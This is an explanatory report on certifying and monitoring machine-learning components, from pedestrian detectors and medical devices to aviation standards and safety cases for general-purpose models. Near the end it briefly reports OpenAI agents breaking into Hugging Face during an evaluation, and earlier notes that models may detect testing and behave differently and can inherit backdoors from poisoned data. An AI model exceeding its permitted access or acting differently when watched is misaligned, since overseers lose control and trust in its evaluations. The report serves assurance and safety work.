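A defence can defeat a standard attack without making the model much safer. For example, a developer might round each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the detector processes it. Most tiny changes then don't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. About 590 of the 10,000 pixels would then cross into a new level, and each would change by 17 times as much as it would without rounding. The score would still fall by about 0.39.

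Testers should know how a defence works and design attacks against it. Even then, a failed attack does not establish an upper bound on what a better attack could achieve.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives such a bound for small changes, whatever method the attacker uses. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The answer cannot change if the attacker's alteration is shorter than

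*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability of the most common class, and *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the converted values are 2.33 and −2.33, so *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula works because shifting an image by a distance *d* shifts its cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, the shift lowers the converted value for the top class by *d*/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. At *d* = 1.16 both values reach zero, so the two classes tie at 50%.

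The radius is measured as a length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the image moves each value by 0.003, less than one step of brightness. A small sticker that changes 10 by 10 pixels by 0.5 in each colour produces a change of length 8.7, which easily exceeds the radius.

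Developers also have to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all come back as "pedestrian", the 3/*n* rule gives *p*_A ≥ 0.997 and a radius of 1.37. With 100,000 copies, the radius grows only to about 2.0. At the detector's speed of 39 milliseconds per image, even 1,000 copies would take 39 seconds, so a car could not do this while driving without far fewer copies or much faster hardware. The classifier also has to work on very noisy images, in which a distant pedestrian may disappear.

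### Benchmarks and red-teaming for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single use from which testers could draw a random sample. A benchmark can show how often the model answers a particular set of questions correctly, and it can reveal that a new version has got worse. It does not give the model's failure rate in a hospital or factory, where the requests will be different. In a study cited in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), even minor changes in the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

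Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke dangerous behaviour, can prove that a failure is possible. If the testers find no failures, the 3/*n* rule does not apply, because they chose their prompts instead of drawing them at random from real use. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which would make the results unreliable whether or not the testers found a failure.

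Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do a proper hazard analysis, because the hazards depend on where others use it. They recommend that developers work through representative applications in detail. A company that builds an application with the model would still have to test the complete system in its own setting.

### A proposal for statistical certification

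Levy and Perl want regulators to replace general demands for safety with a number. In their proposal, an authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate the failure rate without needing access to the weights:

1. RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of an image and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong class for each.
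2. It checks whether these values follow a bell curve, and transforms them if they do not.
3. It uses the curve to calculate how often a random alteration would make the wrong class win.
4. gRoMA averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

An outside laboratory could repeat the procedure after every update, and the public would know what failure rate the authority had accepted. In tests on small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact calculation.

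The proposal becomes unconvincing when Levy and Perl apply it to emergency braking with aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An error of up to 1% gives little indication of whether a method can measure a probability of one in a billion, which is 10 million times smaller. Calculating such a probability from a bell curve relies on the curve's shape six standard deviations from the mean. A sample of 1,000 altered images would rarely contain a value more than about three and a half standard deviations away, so checking the sample does not confirm the shape at six. The target is also a rate per hour, while the tools calculate a probability per altered image.

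Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind gRoMA's margin, to calculate in advance how many images they need, but they do not give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At 39 milliseconds per image, one processor would need almost 3 billion years, even without the altered copies.

gRoMA starts from images that the model classifies correctly, so the result leaves out every pedestrian the detector misses even without any disturbance. Levy and Perl also exclude attackers and conditions outside the agreed range, and they acknowledge that random sampling can overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They describe the procedure for a braking example but report no measurements.

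The method could still be useful for more modest claims. A regulator might require that glare of a stated strength causes the detector to miss no more than 1% of the pedestrians it would otherwise find. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 23,000 images for a margin of 1% and 99% confidence, and a manufacturer could realistically collect that many.

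## Monitoring and retraining in service

Tests and proofs apply to the version of a model that engineers examined, but an automated pipeline may replace that version every week. In *MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI*, Billeter, Denzel and colleagues describe a pipeline that retrains an image model whenever the data changes, evaluates it and stores the new weights with their scores.

Certification is slower than retraining. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Later changes generally require a new submission. In the EU, an update can trigger a new conformity assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) say in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment often leads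 manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. The original evidence still applies to a fixed model, but the model can lose accuracy as patients, scanners or streets change.

### Which evidence survives a change

Even a small change to a model can invalidate a proof about it. Quantisation, for example, stores weights with fewer digits so that a model runs faster. Suppose a neuron multiplies 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 by their weights and adds the results, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01. For a typical input, the rounding errors mostly cancel, and the sum changes by about 0.05. But an input that is 1 wherever the rounding error is positive and 0 everywhere else changes the sum by about 1.25. A proof that relied on a margin of 1 would then no longer hold, even though the test score may hardly change.

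Pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant, causes the same problem. The table shows which evidence engineers have to renew after each kind of change.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Test scores, proofs about the network, total privacy budget | Hazard analysis, if the use is the same |
| Pruning or quantisation | Test scores, proofs about the network, commitment for zero-knowledge proofs | Records of the training data; differential privacy, if the change used no private data |
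| New software library, processor or batch size | Tests and proofs that depend on rounding | Signature on the weights |
| New city or camera, same model | Hazard analysis, test scores | Signature; proofs remain true but may cover the wrong inputs |

A pipeline can detect most of these changes if every test report and proof records the digest of the weights it covers. Before a release, a program hashes the new weights and looks for each required piece of evidence under that digest. If the robustness proof lists only the original weights' digest, the program blocks the quantised version. The records should also identify the test data, software library and processor.

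When the digests do not match, nobody has shown that the new model is as good as the old one, though it may be. If a carmaker moves the camera from the windscreen to the bumper, every digest stays the same even though the earlier test results may no longer apply, so the records also have to state the conditions of use.

### New errors in a better model

A new version can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases the old one got right, which software engineers call a regression. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise a lung-scarring disease on CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's manufacturer, IMVARIA.

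Both versions analysed the same 300 patients and gave the same answer for 96.7% of them. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 220 | 2 |
| Version 1 wrong | 8 | 70 |

The new version raised accuracy from 74% to 76%, but it misclassified two patients whom version 1 had classified correctly. The improvement is uncertain, because if the two versions were equally accurate, their ten disagreements would still split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

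To be released, a new version had to pass a formal test of whether its sensitivity and specificity were less than 10 percentage points below the old version's. Version 2 passed easily. But the test allows a 5% chance of passing an update that is really 10 points worse on one of these measures, so a weekly pipeline that produced 20 such updates would release about one of them on average. If every update were tested on the same 300 patients, developers would also gradually adapt the model to those patients.

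Small losses can also add up over successive updates. If each version may be 1.5 points worse than the one before, ten updates can lower a score by 15 points. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a release system that avoids this by comparing every new version with the original scores. In a test on sepsis prediction, one update had a sensitivity of 70.2%. This was above the system's minimum of 66% but more than 1.5 points below the original 72.3%, so the system sent the update for clinical review. The researchers had deliberately contaminated the training data, so the test shows that the rule works as written but doesn't measure how often it would catch real problems.

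Comparing averages would still miss two new failures in a version that also fixes eight old ones. The pedestrian detector's developers should therefore keep a set of hazardous scenes, including one like the Tempe crossing, and investigate every scene that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Once a model is in service, the system around it can check whether conditions still match those it was tested in. A car, for example, can compare its position with a map of approved roads and read its clock, speedometer and rain sensor. Engineers can verify such checks thoroughly, but the checks cover only conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. They would not flag a person carrying a mattress across an approved road on a dry afternoon.

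An out-of-distribution detector instead estimates how much an input differs from the training data, for example by comparing the network's activations with their usual values. False alarms limit its use on single images. If it flagged 1% of ordinary images, a car that takes ten images a second would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response. Because the detector measures unfamiliarity rather than error, it may also raise no alarm when the model misses a half-hidden pedestrian on a street much like those in the training data.

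Changes are easier to detect across many inputs. Afdideh and colleagues compared batches of patients with a reference group from one hospital on 34 measurements. For each measurement, a statistical test finds the largest difference between the two groups in the share of patients below any given value. The system's drift score appears to be the share of measurements that differ significantly.

With 25 patients per batch, a batch from a second hospital scored higher than one from the original hospital 82% of the time. With 100 or more, it did so every time. At its lower alarm threshold, the system needed batches of 500 to detect the second hospital every time. The researchers saw no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the original hospital, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be about 3%. It could be even higher because the batches came from the same pool of patients.

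A hospital that treated 20 such patients a day would need 25 days to fill a batch of 500, so this kind of monitoring can prompt retraining but cannot protect the next patient. It also misses changes in how the inputs relate to outcomes. If a new treatment makes the same vital signs less dangerous, the predictions get worse while the drift score stays at zero.

According to Afdideh and colleagues, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

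### Guards and shared failures

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating every learned component as an untrusted black box and guarding it. A guard can act immediately, without having to recognise that an input is unusual.

The guard for the pedestrian detector could be a short program that uses radar. At 45 miles per hour, a car that takes 0.2 seconds to apply its brakes and then slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 33 metres to stop. The guard brakes if the radar detects an object in the car's path within that distance plus a safety margin, and the learned detector cannot cancel the command. Engineers can verify such a program for every combination of distance and speed.

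The proof assumes that the radar reports the object. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the guard does nothing, and if it mistakes a metal plate for an obstacle, the car brakes for no reason. Bloomfield and Rushby add that perception is difficult without AI, so a guard may need its own learned model, different from the main one.

How much a second model helps depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the car needs to brake. If the failures are independent, both channels fail with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million demands. If 10% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both, the calculation becomes

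0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

The pair now fails once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. The common cause accounts for almost all of these failures, so a third channel with the same weakness would barely help. Even if only 0.01% of each channel's failures had a common cause, the pair would fail twice as often as it would with fully independent channels.

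Two models trained on the same data have many possible common causes of failure. Their training data has the same missing labels and the same few examples of rare scenes, and both models can inherit a backdoor from the same poisoned images or pretrained network. Changing the architecture or the random starting weights removes none of these causes. If the models also share a camera, glare from a low sun can degrade the input to both.

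The overlap can be strong, as it was for Fibresolve. Version 1 was wrong about 78 patients and version 2 about 72. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about the same patient in about 19 cases, but this happened in 70. This is an extreme case, because version 2 contains version 1's network and its new part was trained on the same patients. Running the old version alongside the new one would be a poor safeguard here.

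Developers can reduce the overlap by using different sensors, training data, annotators and suppliers for each channel, but they still have to measure what remains. By the 3/*n* rule, they need about 300,000 independent demands without a joint failure to show that both channels fail together less than once in 100,000 demands.

### Monitoring data that engineers cannot read

Privacy protections can remove the information that monitoring needs. If a hospital sends encrypted scans to a company's cancer model and then buys a new scanner that produces brighter images, the company cannot detect the change. Short-lived logs also hinder accident investigations. Apple's practice of deleting Private Cloud Compute requests protects users but would leave an investigator with no input to examine. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a tenth of a second because the car had stored its data. Without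 that record, investigators could not have told whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the software detected her and did not brake.

Monitoring can take place where the data is still readable. The hospital could calculate a drift score before encrypting its scans and send the company only the score. It would need reference statistics from the company, and these might reveal something about the patients in the training data.

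To help investigate accidents, a car could keep only the last 30 seconds of images in memory and save an encrypted copy after a collision or hard braking. If the carmaker and the investigating agency each held half of the key, neither could view the images without the other. The recorder would save nothing if the car failed to detect a pedestrian and drove past without hitting her.

A fleet can also report statistics that hide each car's answer. Suppose a carmaker wants to know what share of its cars had an out-of-distribution alarm this week:

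1. Each car flips a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully.
2. On tails it flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever happened.
3. A car with an alarm therefore answers "yes" 75% of the time, and a car without one 25% of the time.
4. The carmaker subtracts 25% from the share of "yes" answers and doubles the result.

If 26% of cars report "yes", the estimate is 2%. A single report changes the odds that a car had an alarm by a factor of at most three, which gives differential privacy with ε of about 1.1 for each weekly report. With 10,000 cars, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 5% would probably be noticeable. With only 100 cars in snowy regions, the standard error is about 9 points, too large to detect the same rise. Private statistics, like private training, work worst for rare conditions. They also give engineers only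 a number, without an image to explain it.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers seek approval for planned updates together with the device, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls this the most developed model outside the EU for approving such changes. A US law of December 2022 provides the legal basis, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain:

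1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, says how often updates are likely and states whether software will install them automatically. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
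3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The FDA's 2025 reissue of the guidance keeps these three parts. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, supporting another make of scanner or adding an input such as age. The device must keep its intended use. The plan allows the manufacturer to release an update without a new submission only if the update follows the plan and passes its tests. Significant changes outside the plan are likely to need a new submission, and departing from the plan can lead to seizure of the device.

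Fibresolve's version 2 followed such a plan. The protocol required it to meet the original device's targets (sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%) and to pass the comparison with version 1. An update could newly misclassify two patients and still meet these criteria.

Few devices have a predetermined change control plan, and the counts conflict. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a team led by Patryk Dabek found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among 168 devices from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, counted 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. The last two counts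 total 50, which is more than Dabek's team found for all three years, so the studies must have used different definitions or records. The preprint also found discrepancies between the FDA's database and the public device summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

The same preprint found that the public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital that buys the device cannot check.

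In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding such plans to the EU's rules for medical devices. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when applying for approval. A similar plan for the pedestrian detector could allow retraining on new streets within the existing ODD, with a separate pass mark for each kind of hazardous scene. It could not cover a fix for a hazard nobody had yet identified, such as a new kind of electric scooter that the detector fails to recognise.

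## Safety standards and the shortfall against them

The FDA can approve planned changes to a machine-learning model because it already accepts such models in medical devices. Aviation regulators are still deciding what evidence would justify installing one in an aircraft. Their established standards require evidence about program code, but a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights.

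### Why code-based standards fit badly

Developers of airborne software follow the DO-178C standard. They write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones and link each to the code that implements it. Following the links backwards exposes code that serves no requirement. The developers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

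Suppose a braking program has a line that makes the car brake earlier on wet roads. If every test uses a dry road, the coverage report shows that this line never ran, so the engineers know which test is missing.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why measuring test coverage does not work for a neural network. Every input passes through all the neurons, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The code for a ReLU has two branches, but a network with thousands of ReLUs will almost certainly use both on its first image. A detector tested on one photograph of an empty street could therefore have the same coverage as one tested on a million varied scenes.

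Tracing requirements to the implementation fails too, because no identifiable group of weights implements "detect children at night". Being unable to trace weights back to requirements is also a security problem, because a reviewer can ask which requirement an unexplained command in ordinary code serves, but cannot tell the weights that hold a backdoor from any others.

The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from workable rules for machine-learning components. But anyone can check their point about coverage by running a network once.

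### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to add "learning assurance" to the conventional process. They would have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works well enough on new inputs. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Applied to the pedestrian detector, the process would run roughly like this:

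1. **Requirements.** Engineers assess the hazards, define the ODD and state what the detector must achieve. The detector must meet the full rigour of its assigned level, even if it is a small part of a larger system.
2. **Data management.** They specify the data, collect and label it, and check that it is accurate and covers the ODD. They keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the network's design, the training software and the performance measures.
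4. **Training.** They train the model and record how they produced it.
5. **Learning process verification.** They test the trained model on independent data and calculate how much worse it might do on new inputs.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the vehicle's processor and show that steps such as quantisation have not made it worse.
7. **Inference model verification.** They test the converted model on that processor, including its response to noise and unusual inputs.
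8. **Independent checks and system verification.** They have the data and learning work checked independently, then test the complete system against its requirements.

Steps 6 and 7 address the problem that many robustness proofs cover a network in exact arithmetic rather than the version that runs in the car. EASA also expects developers to analyse the effect of any later change to the processor or software, because earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

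Step 5 is harder. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing on 500 independent images gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5.5 percentage points above the measured rate. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. Christensen and colleagues, citing EASA guidance, state that no finite set of tests can establish correctness over a large input space.

The process also limits what a secure pipeline can contribute. EASA requires records that link each deployed model to its data and training run, and signed provenance can supply them. But a developer who claims that the training process reliably produces safe models must qualify the training software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on that software and concentrate on the finished model.

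At first, EASA will accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. The US regulator, the FAA, also plans to start with models that do not change after deployment. A pipeline that retrains every week could meet these conditions only by repeating the relevant steps for each release.

### The rules so far

EASA's process is still guidance. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, lists its most recent steps. In March 2024 it published guidance for AI that assists people or works with them. On 10 November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07. In June 2026 it released further draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The draft also covers "advanced automation", including operations with no human user present.

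AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the proposed specifications had closed in March but EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, companies agree special conditions with EASA for each project.

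The specifications are EASA's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in 2026.

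Standards for other industries are further along but less demanding than their titles suggest. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a fault, as in the Tempe crash. A PAS is a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, convert or withdraw.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI in safety functions more generally. It distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, to add requirements.

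### How far certification has got

Christensen and colleagues cite published work showing that learned components can be compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C in selected uses, such as classifying runway signs. They say that standard methods are insufficient above that level and that developers need new frameworks. Compatibility means that a team can produce the kind of evidence the standard requires, not that a regulator has approved a product.

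Collins Aerospace has partly completed the approval process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function uses a small neural network in place of a slower calculation, and it is only DAL D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on a method for showing compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved document. The agreement settles what evidence will count, but approval of the equipment is a separate step. Cofer, one of the three engineers who describe the project, works for Collins.

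Daedalean is working on a more demanding project, a system that uses cameras to detect other aircraft. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), a promotional article, says the company is seeking DAL C approval for an aeroplane version, PilotEye, and a helicopter version. The FAA and EASA are reviewing the technology together. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

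Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a system that warns of runway overruns to be approved first, followed by one that detects traffic. These forecasts are not evidence that EASA has approved either system.

SeeTrue (2026) announced that European aviation authorities had certified its ground-based software for finding prohibited items in CT scans of bags, after a common test programme. The approval covers "image on alarm only" screening, in which staff look at a scan only if the software raises an alarm, so nobody checks the images of bags that it wrongly clears. The software is not airborne equipment, so the approval does not show that a learned component can meet a design assurance level.

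Medicine has many more approved products, but the FDA does not grade them on aviation's scale either, and a doctor can often check a device's output. The pedestrian detector has to work without such a check, and its failure could kill someone.

### Building the detector's case with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages, and each produces part of the argument and its evidence. If the model fails at one stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages and adapts them to reinforcement learning.

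The first stage takes requirements from the system's hazard analysis and assigns some to the learned component. The detector's requirements might include that the car stops for any person in its path at up to 45 miles per hour. With the brakes assumed in the previous section, the car needs 33 metres to stop from that speed.

The second stage turns this into a testable requirement. If the system gets one second to recognise a person before it must brake, the detector has to start working at about 53 metres. The camera takes ten images in that second. The team could require the detector to find the person in at least six of them, and to fail in no more than one encounter in 10,000.

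The third stage sets requirements for four properties of the data. Imrie and colleagues explain each with an example from a different system, but they apply equally to the detector:

- **Relevance:** the images come from the same model of camera as the one in the car.
- **Accuracy:** several annotators check every label, which would help with gaps like those in KITTI.
- **Balance:** the mix of scenes is suitable, with enough hazardous ones for the model to learn from.
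- **Completeness:** the images cover the whole ODD, including night and rain if the car will drive in them.

The team then trains the model, and independent engineers verify it. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure to support the limit of one in 10,000. In the final stage, the team tests the detector in the complete car and records its errors. The table shows where evidence from the pipeline fits.

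| AMLAS stage | Pipeline evidence | What it supports | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | None | – | Did the hazard analysis find every hazard? |
| Safety requirements | None | – | Are the limits strict enough? |
| Data management | Signed dataset | The team used the data it approved | Are the labels right, and are rare scenes included? |
| Model learning | Provenance or a proof of training | The weights came from the stated data and code | Did someone poison the data? |
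| Model verification | Signed results or a proved score | These weights achieved this score | Do the tests resemble the road? |
| Deployment | Signature and attestation | The car loaded the tested weights | Does the detector work with this camera and these brakes? |

AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. The Tempe car would still have been dangerous if its developers had completed all six stages using a requirement that omitted people outside crosswalks.

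*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places AMLAS inside a larger case that also contains an ethics argument. Privacy evidence belongs in the ethics argument, where the people affected or their representatives can weigh privacy against safety. A differential privacy guarantee would support the privacy claim there, but in the safety argument it is a reason for extra tests, because the added noise may make the detector miss more people in rare scenes.

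Federated learning and short-lived logs can remove safety evidence altogether. EASA expects AI systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigation, and a policy of deleting every input would prevent that recording.

The value of safety cases is less certain than their long use suggests. The UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire, and other British industries followed after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod showed that they can become a paper exercise. A reviewer should therefore be able to reject the detector's safety case, and the team should record in advance which results would make it withdraw the car.

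### How an attack undermines the safety argument

Many safety arguments rely on faults being random. A 32-bit checksum, for example, misses random corruption of a file about once in 4.3 billion cases, which is good protection against a failing memory chip. But an attacker who changes a model's weights can recalculate the checksum, so the check passes every time. A digital signature prevents this as long as the attacker cannot use the signing key.

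Redundancy has the same weakness. The previous section's figure of one joint failure in 100 million demands holds only if the two channels fail independently. An attacker who controls the update server for both can disable them at once. A malicious update could also reach a million cars overnight, while random faults tend to affect one car at a time.

Security standards connect to safety work at several points. Under ISO/SAE 21434, carmakers list the damage an attack could cause, including injuries, and rate how feasible the attack is. Aircraft developers use DO-326A to assess security alongside safety, so an attack with catastrophic effects gets the same attention as a catastrophic failure. Under IEC 62443, engineers divide an industrial plant into zones and protect each one according to the skill and resources of the attackers it must resist.

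These ratings cannot be used directly in a safety calculation, because "low" attack feasibility is not a rate per hour and cannot be counted towards a target of 10⁻⁹. A rating can also change in a day if someone publishes a new technique or steals a key. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them.

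A carmaker can link its safety case to its security analysis without combining the numbers from each. Wherever the safety case assumes that two channels fail independently, the carmaker can list the security controls that keep an attacker from reaching both. If one of those controls fails, the engineers know which safety claims they can no longer rely on. If someone stole the signing key, for instance, they would have to check the fleet before relying again on the claim that every car runs the tested weights.

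Safety and security work can still conflict over timing. Security engineers want to install a patch within days, but the patch may change the software library that the detector's tests and proofs depend on. The safety case should specify in advance which tests an urgent patch must pass and how the car will operate until the remaining tests are finished.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

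Critics and AI developers disagree about whether any of these methods suit a model that can both write software and summarise medical notes. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They argue that the companies have kept terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but replaced the established methods with weaker ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and their paper is mainly about military uses.

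Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths per million people per year, which would allow 34,000 deaths a year in a country of 340 million. The figure is high because Starr based it on the everyday risks that people already accept, and he proposed a far lower target for designers. He thought technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say governments have set no such limits for AI, which has left developers to choose their own.

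The lack of a limit on failure rates is a gap. If testers provoke a dangerous answer in one of 1,000 attempts, they cannot tell whether the model is safe enough until someone decides what rate is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about developers' motives, because a change in terminology does not show the reason for it. A limit as strict as those in aviation would also be of little use if nobody could measure a model's failure rate that precisely.

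They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to rely on an average alone. But a driverless car replaces a human driver, so comparing their rates of serious injury is useful evidence of whether the car does more harm.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby examined companies' and governments' safety frameworks for advanced AI and found only weak assurance, such as red-teaming. The frameworks' remedies were adjustments to the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". A research proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI did better, but explicitly covered only three of the eight steps they set out. It left out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most important and most likely to fail.

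Some developers have since adopted part of this advice. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute has published templates. In these safety cases, developers usually argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a new kind of cyberattack, or that they can control the model.

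Feakins and colleagues find that such cases cover too little of a model's life cycle. Most focus on whether a finished model is safe to release, with little about how the developer designed and trained it. In aviation, engineers work to make a design safe from the start, and test flights are only one of the checks on it. Feakins and colleagues also point to a template that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why failure in those tests means that a determined attacker with better tools would fail too.

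The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their point about timing. OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation, so a safety case limited to a model's public release would not have covered it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the whole safety-case approach and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case organises the evidence as developers gather it. Their reply answers the objection only if someone independent reviews the case, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to interpret its own evidence favourably.

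Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers typically don't know where customers will use their model, and developers can argue that they cannot analyse hazards without knowing this. They could still carry out a full hazard analysis for the contexts they know well, including their own chat services and the servers on which they train and test models.

The car industry already has a partial answer for other uses. Under ISO 26262, a chip supplier that doesn't know which car will contain its product can develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states the conditions and safety requirements it has assumed, and the carmaker checks that they hold in the car. An AI developer could likewise publish the languages, types of task and kinds of oversight that its evidence covers.

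The comparison has limits, because a carmaker can measure whether a chip stays within its temperature range, but no instrument can measure whether a new request resembles those used to test a language model. Merely rewording a request can change the model's answer. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend guards here too, although they concede that for many tasks the guard would itself need AI.

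Some hazards depend more on what a model can do than on where a customer installs it. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any product that gives the public access to it. Tests of dangerous abilities suit this kind of hazard, which an analysis of one customer's application could easily miss.

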